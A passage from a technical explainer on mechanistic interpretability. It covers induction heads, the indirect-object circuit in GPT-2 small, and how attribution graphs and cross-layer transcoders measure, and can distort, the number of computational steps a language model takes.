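Each further run allows one more head per path, and the improvement in the model's predictions shows how much the longer paths contribute. Allowing two heads instead of one helped very little, so information in this small model mostly reached the output through a single head or none. But the recorded attention patterns stay fixed, so the test leaves out Q- and K-composition, and this model's most interesting mechanism depends on K-composition.

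### Induction heads

If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, a model can predict "Potter" by finding the earlier "Harry" and copying the word after it. Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this and named them induction heads. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism has two steps:

1. At "Potter", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds "Harry" to the vector there.
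2. At the second "Harry", a head in the second layer forms a query for positions that hold "Harry" as their previous token. The key at "Potter" matches. The head attends to that position and copies "Potter", which raises its score as the next token.

A model with one attention layer can't do this. In the first layer, the vector at "Potter" contains nothing about the word before it, so no key can match on that word. Only attention can bring the information there, and it arrives too late for other heads in the same layer to use. A one-layer model can at most learn general associations of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Elhage and colleagues confirmed the difference by feeding the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right positions, although no association learned in training could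 have helped.

The length of this circuit depends on the route. Information from "Potter" passes through one head to reach the output, a path of two links. Information from "Harry" passes through two heads, a path of three links, because it must first reach the key at "Potter". The researchers later fixed a bug and reported in a correction to the paper that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

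The induction circuit needs two attention layers in the right order, but they don't have to be adjacent. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also contain many induction heads built on K-composition with a previous-token head. In a deeper model, the two steps can occur in more pairs of layers, and there is no obvious need for a third step.

### The indirect-object circuit, step by step

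The circuit with which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" contains an induction mechanism as one of its parts. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backward from the output with a method they named path patching. They ran the model on the sentence but changed what one head passed to chosen later parts, using the head's output for a version with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the connection mattered. In forward order, the circuit works like this:

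1. At "went", the word after the first "John", previous-token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", because step 1 left "John" there. Both kinds write a signal that the name is a repeat, along with the position of its first occurrence.
3. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal to the final position.
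4. Also at "to", name movers attend to the earlier names. The signal in their queries steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Much of the information these heads pass to one another is the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the model's preference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads are therefore doing something here other than copying the next word.

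If the circuit avoids repeated names, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%.

The circuit's 26 heads occupy all but one of GPT-2 small's 12 layers (counting from 1):

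| Role | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 1, 4 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 3, 5 |
| Induction | 4 | 6, 7 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 8, 9 |
| Name mover | 3 | 10, 11 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 11, 12 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 10, 11, 12 |

Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers take over when the ordinary ones are missing.

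Every role is spread over at least two layers, and layer 11 contains three roles. Duplicate-token heads (layers 1 and 4) and previous-token heads (layers 3 and 5) interleave because neither role depends on the other. Although the circuit occupies 11 layers, its longest chain of roles has only four heads and five links, running from previous-token to induction to S-inhibition to name mover heads. The route that starts with a duplicate-token head has three heads and four links.

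That length excludes the MLPs. Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on them, and in path patching a connection between two heads can run through any MLPs between them. The model fails at the task without its later MLPs, so some of these connections probably contain further steps.

The list of heads may also be incomplete. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But they then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the difference reached 87% of the original preference, so the full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

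### Tracing the links in a single run

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested the connections with a different method, UNPACK, which needs only one ordinary forward pass. UNPACK holds the attention patterns and each MLP neuron's activation at their values from that pass, so each component's input splits into separate contributions from earlier components. It then divides credit for the predicted token among the components that raised the token's score, divides each component's credit among its inputs, and continues back to the embeddings. At each attention head, it traces credit through the query, key and value separately.

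On 100 prompts, the method recovered the connections that path patching had found. S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. Duplicate-token and induction heads ranked first and second among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values, and previous-token heads ranked third among the inputs to the induction heads' keys.

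These rankings exclude heads in the first layer, which get a lot of credit whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues compared each prompt with one in which no name repeats. In the prompts without a repeated name, most of the heads known from the circuit appeared much less often among the inputs, while first-layer heads appeared just as often. The first layer seems to act as a constant input to later heads. Counting every such connection as a step would produce paths that have little to do with the task.

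They also examined a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described in GPT-2 small in 2023. It completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Its steps match the layers more closely. The MLP in layer 9 was the largest input to the MLP in layer 10, the fourth largest to the one in layer 11, and only the 39th largest to the one in layer 12. The connection weakened with distance, as it would in a chain of neighbouring layers. But heads in layers 6 to 10 took their values from MLPs in layers 2 to 4, so some of the circuit's links skip several layers.

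### Do these circuits get longer in larger models?

If each step needed its own share of the layers, the same circuit should grow longer as models get deeper. In an early comparison, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that the same algorithms and kinds of heads can recur at different sizes, and that larger models tend to have larger circuits. But a circuit can grow without becoming longer. For example, a circuit with eight S-inhibition heads working in parallel would be larger than one with four, but its path from input to output would have the same number of links.

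Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads affected the output directly, but some of them didn't attend to either name. The larger model therefore seems to do something more complicated in its last steps, though they didn't establish what.

UNPACK provides newer evidence from five Pythia models with 12 to 32 layers. Chen and colleagues measured how much each occurrence of "John" contributes to predicting "John" as the next word. Without suppression, both occurrences should contribute positively, since heads can copy the name from either place. If the second "John" triggers suppression, it should contribute less than the first, or even negatively.

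| Pythia model | Layers | Credit to first "John" | Credit to second "John" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 24.7 |
| 410M | 24 | 48.8 | −18.1 | 66.9 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 41.3 | −39.6 | 80.9 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 35.1 | 3.4 | 31.7 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 33.9 | −29.3 | 63.2 |

The figures are percentages of all positive credit in the prompt. The gap is positive at every size, so the mechanism probably exists in all five models. The gap doesn't grow steadily with layer count. It is widest in a 24-layer model and differs by a factor of two between the two 32-layer models. Chen and colleagues suggest the circuit may be less structured in the 2.8B model.

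But this credit is a sum over all paths from a word to the output, so the same total could come from chains of three heads or of twelve. The results show that suppression persists in deeper models, but not how many steps it takes. Listing the paths would answer that, but their number grows very quickly with depth. UNPACK discards weak paths to keep the search manageable, so it could miss a long path made of many small contributions.

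Li and Subramani recorded where in the stack the parts of a circuit lie. They studied six tasks, including the one about Mary and John, in five models with 26 to 36 layers. With their usual cutoff of the top-scoring 10%, most circuits extended over much of the stack. With a stricter cutoff of 1%, one of their two scoring methods selected mainly parts in the early and middle layers. Addition in the two Gemma 2 models was an exception, with most of its top parts in the last few layers.

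The scoring method made a large difference here too. EAP-IG uses gradients, averaged over several points between a normal and an altered prompt, to estimate the effect of patching each part. RelP uses modified gradients and generally placed circuits in later layers. For the sentence about Mary and John, attention heads made up 5% of Gemma 2 2B's circuit under EAP-IG but 81% under RelP. EAP-IG also produced the same circuit for this sentence as for evaluating logical expressions.

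The cutoff explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a total of 234 attention heads and MLPs, so a 10% circuit contains about 24 of them. Nearly all the parts EAP-IG selects are MLPs, so the circuit has a part in almost every layer, whatever the task. Because the cutoff is a percentage, a model with more heads and MLPs also gets a larger circuit. The positions of the selected MLPs don't show whether they form one long chain or each add to the output independently, with every path passing through only one of them.

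## Path length in feature circuits

To tell one long chain from many separate contributions, researchers need to measure how strongly each part of a model influences the others. An attribution graph shows this for a single prompt, with learned features as its nodes. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to calculate the average path length from prompt to prediction in an 18-layer model. The average was 2.3 links with one type of transcoder and 3.7 with another.

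### Replacing the MLPs with features

MLPs are hard to trace through because they are nonlinear and their neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder avoids both problems by approximating the MLP with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Let $u_l$ be the vector that the MLP in layer l reads. The transcoder first computes how active each feature is:

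$$z_l = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, u_l\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{l}$ is the direction that one feature responds to. JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A per-layer transcoder then estimates the MLP's output as

$$\hat{m}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, z_l$$

so each active feature adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by its activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from earlier layers contribute as well:

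$$\hat{m}_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z_k$$

In an 18-layer model, a cross-layer feature in layer 3 has one encoder vector but 16 decoder vectors, one for each MLP from layer 3 to layer 18, so it can write something different at each layer.

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{m}_l$ and the real output $m_l$, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on the 18-layer model has 10 million features. On average, 88 are active at each token, and the normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%.

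They then ran the model with all its MLPs replaced by these estimates. Its top prediction matched the original model's for only 50% of test tokens. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. An error in one layer changes the input to later layers, so errors compound. The researchers therefore trace circuits with a corrected version that applies to only one prompt.

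### Making the connections linear

They build this version, the local replacement model, in three steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales vectors.
2. They replace each MLP with transcoder features and add back whatever the features missed, as a constant. Each such constant is an error node, and there is one for every layer and token position.
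3. They freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.

On this prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. The benefit is that each feature's threshold is the only nonlinear operation left, so everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed matrices.

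The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. The weight of the edge from feature s to a later feature t is

$$E_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le l < \ell_t} d_{s,l}^{\top}\, J_{l \to t}\, e_t$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of s, $d_{s,l}$ is the vector s writes at layer l, and $e_t$ is the direction t reads. The layers of s and t are $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_{l \to t}$ carries a vector from the MLP output of layer l, at the position of s, to the layer and position where t reads. The formula carries everything s writes before t's layer to t and measures how much of it lies along the direction t reads.

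Suppose feature s is in layer 4 and has an activation of 2. It writes (1, 0) at layer 4 and (0.5, 0) at layer 5. Feature t, in layer 6 at the same token position, reads along (0.6, 0.8). If no attention head or rescaling changes the written vectors on the way, their dot products with t's read direction sum to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Multiplying by the activation gives the edge from s to t a weight of 1.8. A per-layer feature that wrote only the first vector would have an edge weight of 1.2.

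The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so each weight is a share of that total. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same result for graphs built with per-layer transcoders.

### Attention heads inside a single edge

A single edge from s to t can include paths that pass through several attention heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention* (2025) that an edge in these graphs adds up all possible routes through heads in every layer. At each layer between s and t, information can stay in the residual stream or move through one of the heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 options per layer, or 371,293 routes across five layers, before counting the token positions the information could visit.

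The routes can involve many attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined a graph of GPT-2 completing "The opposite of 'large' is". It took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attribution that passed through attention, but five after further training made attention sparse.

The length of a path in an attribution graph depends on how many MLP features it passes through, regardless of how many attention heads lie between them. Two heads in sequence between one feature and the next count as a single link, but the same path has three links in a circuit that treats heads as nodes.

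### Averaging over paths

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so counting every path equally would say little. Ameisen and colleagues weight each path by its influence. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_{s' \to t}|}$$

The influence of a path is the product of these shares along its links. Multiplying A by itself adds up the influence of all two-link paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-link paths, and so on. If t is the output and e runs over the token embeddings, the influence of paths with exactly k links is

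$$p_k = \sum_{e} \left(A^k\right)_{te}$$

and the average path length, weighted by influence, is

$$\bar{k} = \frac{\sum_k k\, p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Take a graph with four nodes: an embedding X, a feature F in layer 3, a feature G in layer 9, and the output Y. F's only input is X. G gets an edge of 1 from X and an edge of 3 from F. Y gets 2 from X, −3 from F and 5 from G. With nodes in the order X, F, G, Y, the normalised matrix is

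$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Four paths lead from X to Y:

| Path | Links | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 1 | 0.2 |
| X → F → Y | 2 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| X → G → Y | 2 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| X → F → G → Y | 3 | 1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |

The bottom-left entries of A, $A^2$ and $A^3$ are 0.2, 0.425 and 0.375, which match the totals for one, two and three links. The average path length is 0.2 × 1 + 0.425 × 2 + 0.375 × 3 = 2.175 links.

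The average would be the same whether F and G were in layers 8 and 9 or layers 1 and 18. Only their order matters, because edges can run only from earlier layers to later ones. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, 17 layers have an MLP, so the longest possible path has 18 links.

The edge from F to Y is negative, so F lowers the output's score, but it counts the same as a positive edge. Influence measures how much passes along a path, regardless of whether it helps or hurts the prediction. Two strong paths that cancel each other out would both count in full.

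To test whether influence reflects anything in the original model, the researchers disabled features one by one on 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. The rank correlation between influence and actual effect was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test, they disturbed the model and its local replacement in the same way. The directions of the effects agreed fairly well one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8) but diverged over more layers. Influence is thus a reasonable guide to short-range connections but a weaker one to paths that cross many layers.

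### One model, two path lengths

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders of both types, each with 10 million features, on the same 18-layer model. They list the path lengths next to graphs for a prompt that asks for an analogy between capitals. The other two scores accompany graphs for a sentence ending in "telephone":

| Transcoder | Average path length | Replacement score | Completeness score |
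|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

A separate comparison, averaged over prompts from ordinary text, also found shorter paths with cross-layer transcoders.

The same model, with the same weights and prompt, therefore has two measured depths, one about 60% greater than the other. An average path of 2.3 links passes through 1.3 features on its way to the output, and one of 3.7 links passes through 2.7. Both figures are far below 18, so by this measure most influence travels along paths that skip most of the MLPs.

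Much of the difference comes from amplification, in which similar features in successive layers activate one another, as a series of Copenhagen features did in one per-layer graph. A cross-layer transcoder can merge the whole series into one feature. Researchers disagree about whether this removes repetition or hides real steps.

The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write it as

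$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{tv}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{tv}}$$

where $f_v$ is the share of node v's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, and $B_{tv}$ is v's total influence on the output along paths of any length. The output itself counts with a weight of 1. A node whose inputs are mostly known earns partial credit, even if an error node interrupts the path further back.

Error nodes also affect path length. Suppose the transcoder in the four-node example failed to learn F, so that an error node supplied F's contribution instead. An error node has no inputs, so every path from X through F disappears. Only X → Y (0.2) and X → G → Y (0.125) remain. The replacement score is 0.325 and the completeness score is 0.55. The average path length falls from 2.175 to 1.38, so the circuit looks shorter even though the model has not changed.

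A long path is more prone to this problem because it depends on more features, and one missing feature is enough to break it. Because the replacement scores differ so much (0.61 and 0.37), the two averages would describe different portions of the model's computation. The per-layer average might be even higher if its graph had fewer gaps.

A high replacement score does not prove that a model running entirely on features would predict the same text as the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups the score with measures of reconstruction, which concern how well the features approximate the MLP outputs. In a joint replication by several research groups, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced in 2025, extra training brought the predictions of a replacement model for GPT-2 closer to the original's, reducing a measure of the gap from 0.33 to 0.20. Yet its replacement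 score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What the count leaves out

The largest omission comes from freezing the attention patterns. An attribution graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model. The prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers 1776 as answer A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C, and the model answers B.

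To answer correctly, the model has to identify 1945 as the correct year and connect it to its letter. The attribution graph contains neither step. It traces the answer to features active on the tokens after "(B)" and directly to the letter "B". These paths are short, and none involves the war. Where the model attended determined the answer, but the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. The researchers later found three features that seemed to mark correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

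The same omission makes an induction circuit look like a simple copy. It would also remove most of GPT-2 small's circuit for Mary and John, where previous-token and S-inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend. Of the four heads in the chain, only the name mover would remain, and its copying of "Mary" to the output could appear as a single link.

A second gap is that a graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, but a model may depend on one feature switching another off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are active by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them. That suppression is a step towards giving an answer, but the suppressed features have no node because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented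 "Michael Batkin", for whom the features stayed active.

Error nodes can also hide most of a circuit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

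These errors vary by layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With the same number of active features in every layer, the transcoder left 5% to 12% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. Letting the transcoder move active features to the layers that needed them reduced the unexplained share in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. If intermediate steps tend to happen in the middle layers, they happen where the features explain the least of the MLP outputs.

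Over 100 prompts, the four transcoders in that study had replacement scores of 0.577 to 0.617, so around 40% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain attention patterns. Before a head turns its attention scores into shares, the score between a query position q and a key position k is

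$$\text{score}(q, k) = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is approximately a sum of feature directions $v$ scaled by their activations $z$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}(q, k) \approx \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z_j\; v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

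Feature i is active at the query position and feature j at the key position. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. (The full formula also has bias and error terms.)

The researchers also had to find out which heads carried each edge. With transcoders, the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore switched to sparse autoencoders, which learn to break a vector into features that reconstruct it. They trained one on the residual stream at each layer and drew edges only between features in neighbouring layers. An edge could then pass through several heads in parallel but never in sequence.

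For the question about World War II, a fairly small set of heads carried the letter B to the answer. These heads tended to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening those features on answer B and adding them to answer A or C confirmed this mechanism. In the graph, the "correct answer" features appeared to come from combining features for 1945 with features for the end of the war. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so it is still unclear how the model matched the question to the year.

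A second example suggests that an attention pattern can itself perform a step of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to no. The comparison took place inside the heads, without a separate feature for the right answer. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

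Such a comparison is hard to fit into path length because it involves two features at once, one at each position. An edge joins one source to one target, so the powers of A have no term for such a pair.

Restricting edges to neighbouring layers changes the count even more. Every path from the embeddings to the output must then pass through every layer, so the 18-layer model would get a path length of about 18 on any prompt. That length results from how the researchers chose to draw the graph, and many of the links might only carry an unchanged feature up the residual stream.

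### Path length in other models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the same average for a model with a different number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues could have calculated it for 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, since the replacement score uses the same matrix, but they report only the two scores. It is therefore unknown whether doubling the layer count would double the average path length or leave it near 2 or 3.

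Other researchers have measured different kinds of path length. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, had Llama-3 8B answer questions using retrieved documents and grouped the features in its attribution graphs by token. On each of three sets of questions, they compared 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones. The longest path tended to be longer for correct answers, and Qwen-3 8B showed a similar pattern. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used the shortest path from any prompt token to the output as one of many clues for detecting reasoning errors. Its hypothesis was that if this path is long or doesn't exist, the model is ignoring its instructions.

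In the four-node example, the longest path has three links, the shortest has one, and the average is about 2.2. The longest path would still have three links if its influence were close to zero, so its length is a poor measure of the typical route. The maximum length also depends on which weak connections the software keeps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

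Newer tools give units of attention their own nodes in the graph. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. A single edge that passes through attention in older graphs can become two edges in these, so their path lengths would not be comparable with Anthropic's 2.3 and 3.7. A fair test of whether paths grow with layer count would need the same kind of transcoder and similar replacement scores in both models. Otherwise, a deeper model with more error nodes could appear to have shorter paths.

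## One feature across many layers, or several steps

In Anthropic's 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder shortened paths largely by merging similar features in successive layers. This merging gives a better count of the model's steps if those layers were computing one feature together, but it hides a step if a later layer was using an earlier layer's result to compute something new.

### Cross-layer superposition

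In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. In cross-layer superposition, the neurons that represent a feature are in different layers, and those layers behave like one wide layer.

Suppose a network has 100 on-off inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. There are 4,950 pairs, but one MLP with 100 neurons can compute them all if each neuron contributes to many pairs. The same neurons could instead be scattered at random over 20 layers, about five to a layer. If the inputs and the results occupy separate parts of the residual stream, no MLP reads what another has written. Each neuron then computes what it did in the single MLP, and the residual stream adds up the contributions, so the results after layer 20 are the same.

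Each AND takes one step in this network, even if its neurons are scattered over 40 layers. Halfway up the stack, however, about half the contributions are missing, so a tool examining the residual stream there would show partial sums with no clear meaning.

In a multi-step circuit, one layer computes an intermediate feature and a later layer uses it to compute a different one. The order of the layers then matters, and combining the two into one wide layer would change the method.

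### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the attribution graph contains a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, the path collapses to features in layer 1.

They see two advantages in this. Nobody has to recognise and group the duplicates by hand, and a missing feature is less likely to break the graph. For example, if a transcoder had a 90% chance of learning each feature, independently of the others, it would learn all seven only 48% of the time.

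They also warn that the cross-layer version has a different causal structure from the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the model itself contains this loop, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

The Copenhagen chain also differs somewhat from the scattered AND gates, because its features interact in the per-layer graph, while the AND-gate neurons never do. The Copenhagen features represent the same concept from layer to layer, so it is reasonable to treat them as amplification of one feature. Merging the loop with Denmark is harder to justify because the concept changes.

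Cross-layer transcoders perform better than per-layer transcoders by the usual measures. In their joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and on GPT-2 this held even with the same number of parameters. But they list as open questions why the cross-layer connections help and what those connections correspond to in the model.

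One of the paper's experiments tested a version in which a feature writes the same vector to every layer, with only its strength adjusted. This version did no better than another weight-sharing design, which performed about as well as per-layer transcoders. If cross-layer features normally wrote the same thing to every layer, the restriction should have reduced performance only slightly. The advantage of cross-layer transcoders may therefore depend on writing different things at different layers. That could mean that higher layers represent the same concept differently, or that one feature is standing in for several steps.

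### How many layers a feature covers

Other tools give mixed evidence on how common cross-layer features are. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several layers. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a crosscoder that reads from and writes to every layer of an 18-layer model has a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. The layers must therefore have a lot in common, but this doesn't show that they compute features together, since the residual stream can also carry a finished feature unchanged to later layers.

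*fmxcoders* (2026) reports that ordinary crosscoders mostly fail to find features that depend on many layers. The crosscoders' output weights are spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether a feature is active. Features that depend on so few layers tend to detect surface patterns such as digits, while those that draw on several layers more consistently detect concepts such as US states.

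The paper's improved crosscoder shares weights across layers and randomly hides layers during training, which penalises features that rely on just one layer. This roughly doubled a measure of how consistently a feature's layers work together. That is partly what the training was designed to reward, but the improved crosscoder also reduced reconstruction error by 25% to 50% in four models, so it probably captured real structure that ordinary crosscoders had missed.

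Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers. Across 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers, but for any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. The variance of a feature's activity over layers was about 100 times greater across tokens than for a single token. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at one layer and stay on in the layers above.

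A concept therefore doesn't have a fixed place in the stack, and a circuit's position can shift between prompts even if its steps are the same. In larger models, features were active at more layers, as expected if each layer changes the residual stream less. However, the method may underestimate how many layers a feature lasts, because by default the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer. A feature can drop out of the count while remaining in the stream.

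### A two-step circuit with one step missing

Nobody knows the true circuit behind most behaviour in a language model, so it is hard to tell when a transcoder has skipped a step. Georg Lange and colleagues avoided this problem in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, by setting the weights of a tiny network by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is +1 if true and −1 if false.

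The network has a residual stream and two MLP layers, without attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1 and f is 0. In the reverse case, f is 1 and e is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h works the same way for c and d. All four add up to 2 only when both XORs are true, so i is 1 in that case and 0 for every other input.

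The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final result directly to the second layer's output. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

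A feature's threshold is what allows it to recognise an entire input at once. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four features of this form, one for each true case, add up to i on all 16 inputs without using e, f, g or h.

The path from the inputs through the first and then the second layer to the output has three links in the real network but two in the transcoder's version. Researchers call a circuit faithful if it shows the steps the model performs as well as matching its output, so this circuit isn't faithful. The network stopped working when the researchers blocked the first layer's results from reaching the second, so the two layers had not been computing i in superposition.

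Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network perfectly. Their second layer was active only when the answer was true, and it read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. This was not guaranteed, because a, b, c and d are still in the residual stream at the second layer, and four features like the one above could have read them there. Those features would have been just as accurate, with no more of them active at once. Restricting each feature to one layer ensures that something in the second layer produces i, but not that it uses the first layer's results.

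### Why training rewards the shortcut

The shortcut pays off because of the penalty that keeps most features inactive. In Anthropic's version, an active feature adds

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\, \lVert w \rVert\, z\right)$$

to the penalty, where z is its activation, λ and c are constants, and w is all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of N layers, the length of w is √N. Writing the same N vectors with separate features would give a total length of N.

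In the XOR network, giving an existing first-layer feature a second vector of length 1 raises its combined length from 1 to 1.41, whereas activating a separate feature in the second layer would add 1. The difference grows with the number of layers, since 16 such vectors have a combined length of 4 in one feature but a total length of 16 in separate features.

The tanh function increases the difference because it levels off at 1. With c and z chosen so that their product is 1, the feature with 16 vectors has a penalty of about 1.0λ, compared with 12.2λ for 16 separate features. Once a feature is strongly active, it can write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

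This discount is useful when several layers compute a feature together, because it encourages the transcoder to learn that feature only once. But the discount also applies when the layers perform different steps.

Some transcoders directly limit the number of active features instead of using a penalty, and extra decoder vectors don't count toward that limit. Zhuo and colleagues use such a limit and rank features by activation times the combined length of their decoder vectors, so writing to more layers can improve a feature's chance of being selected.

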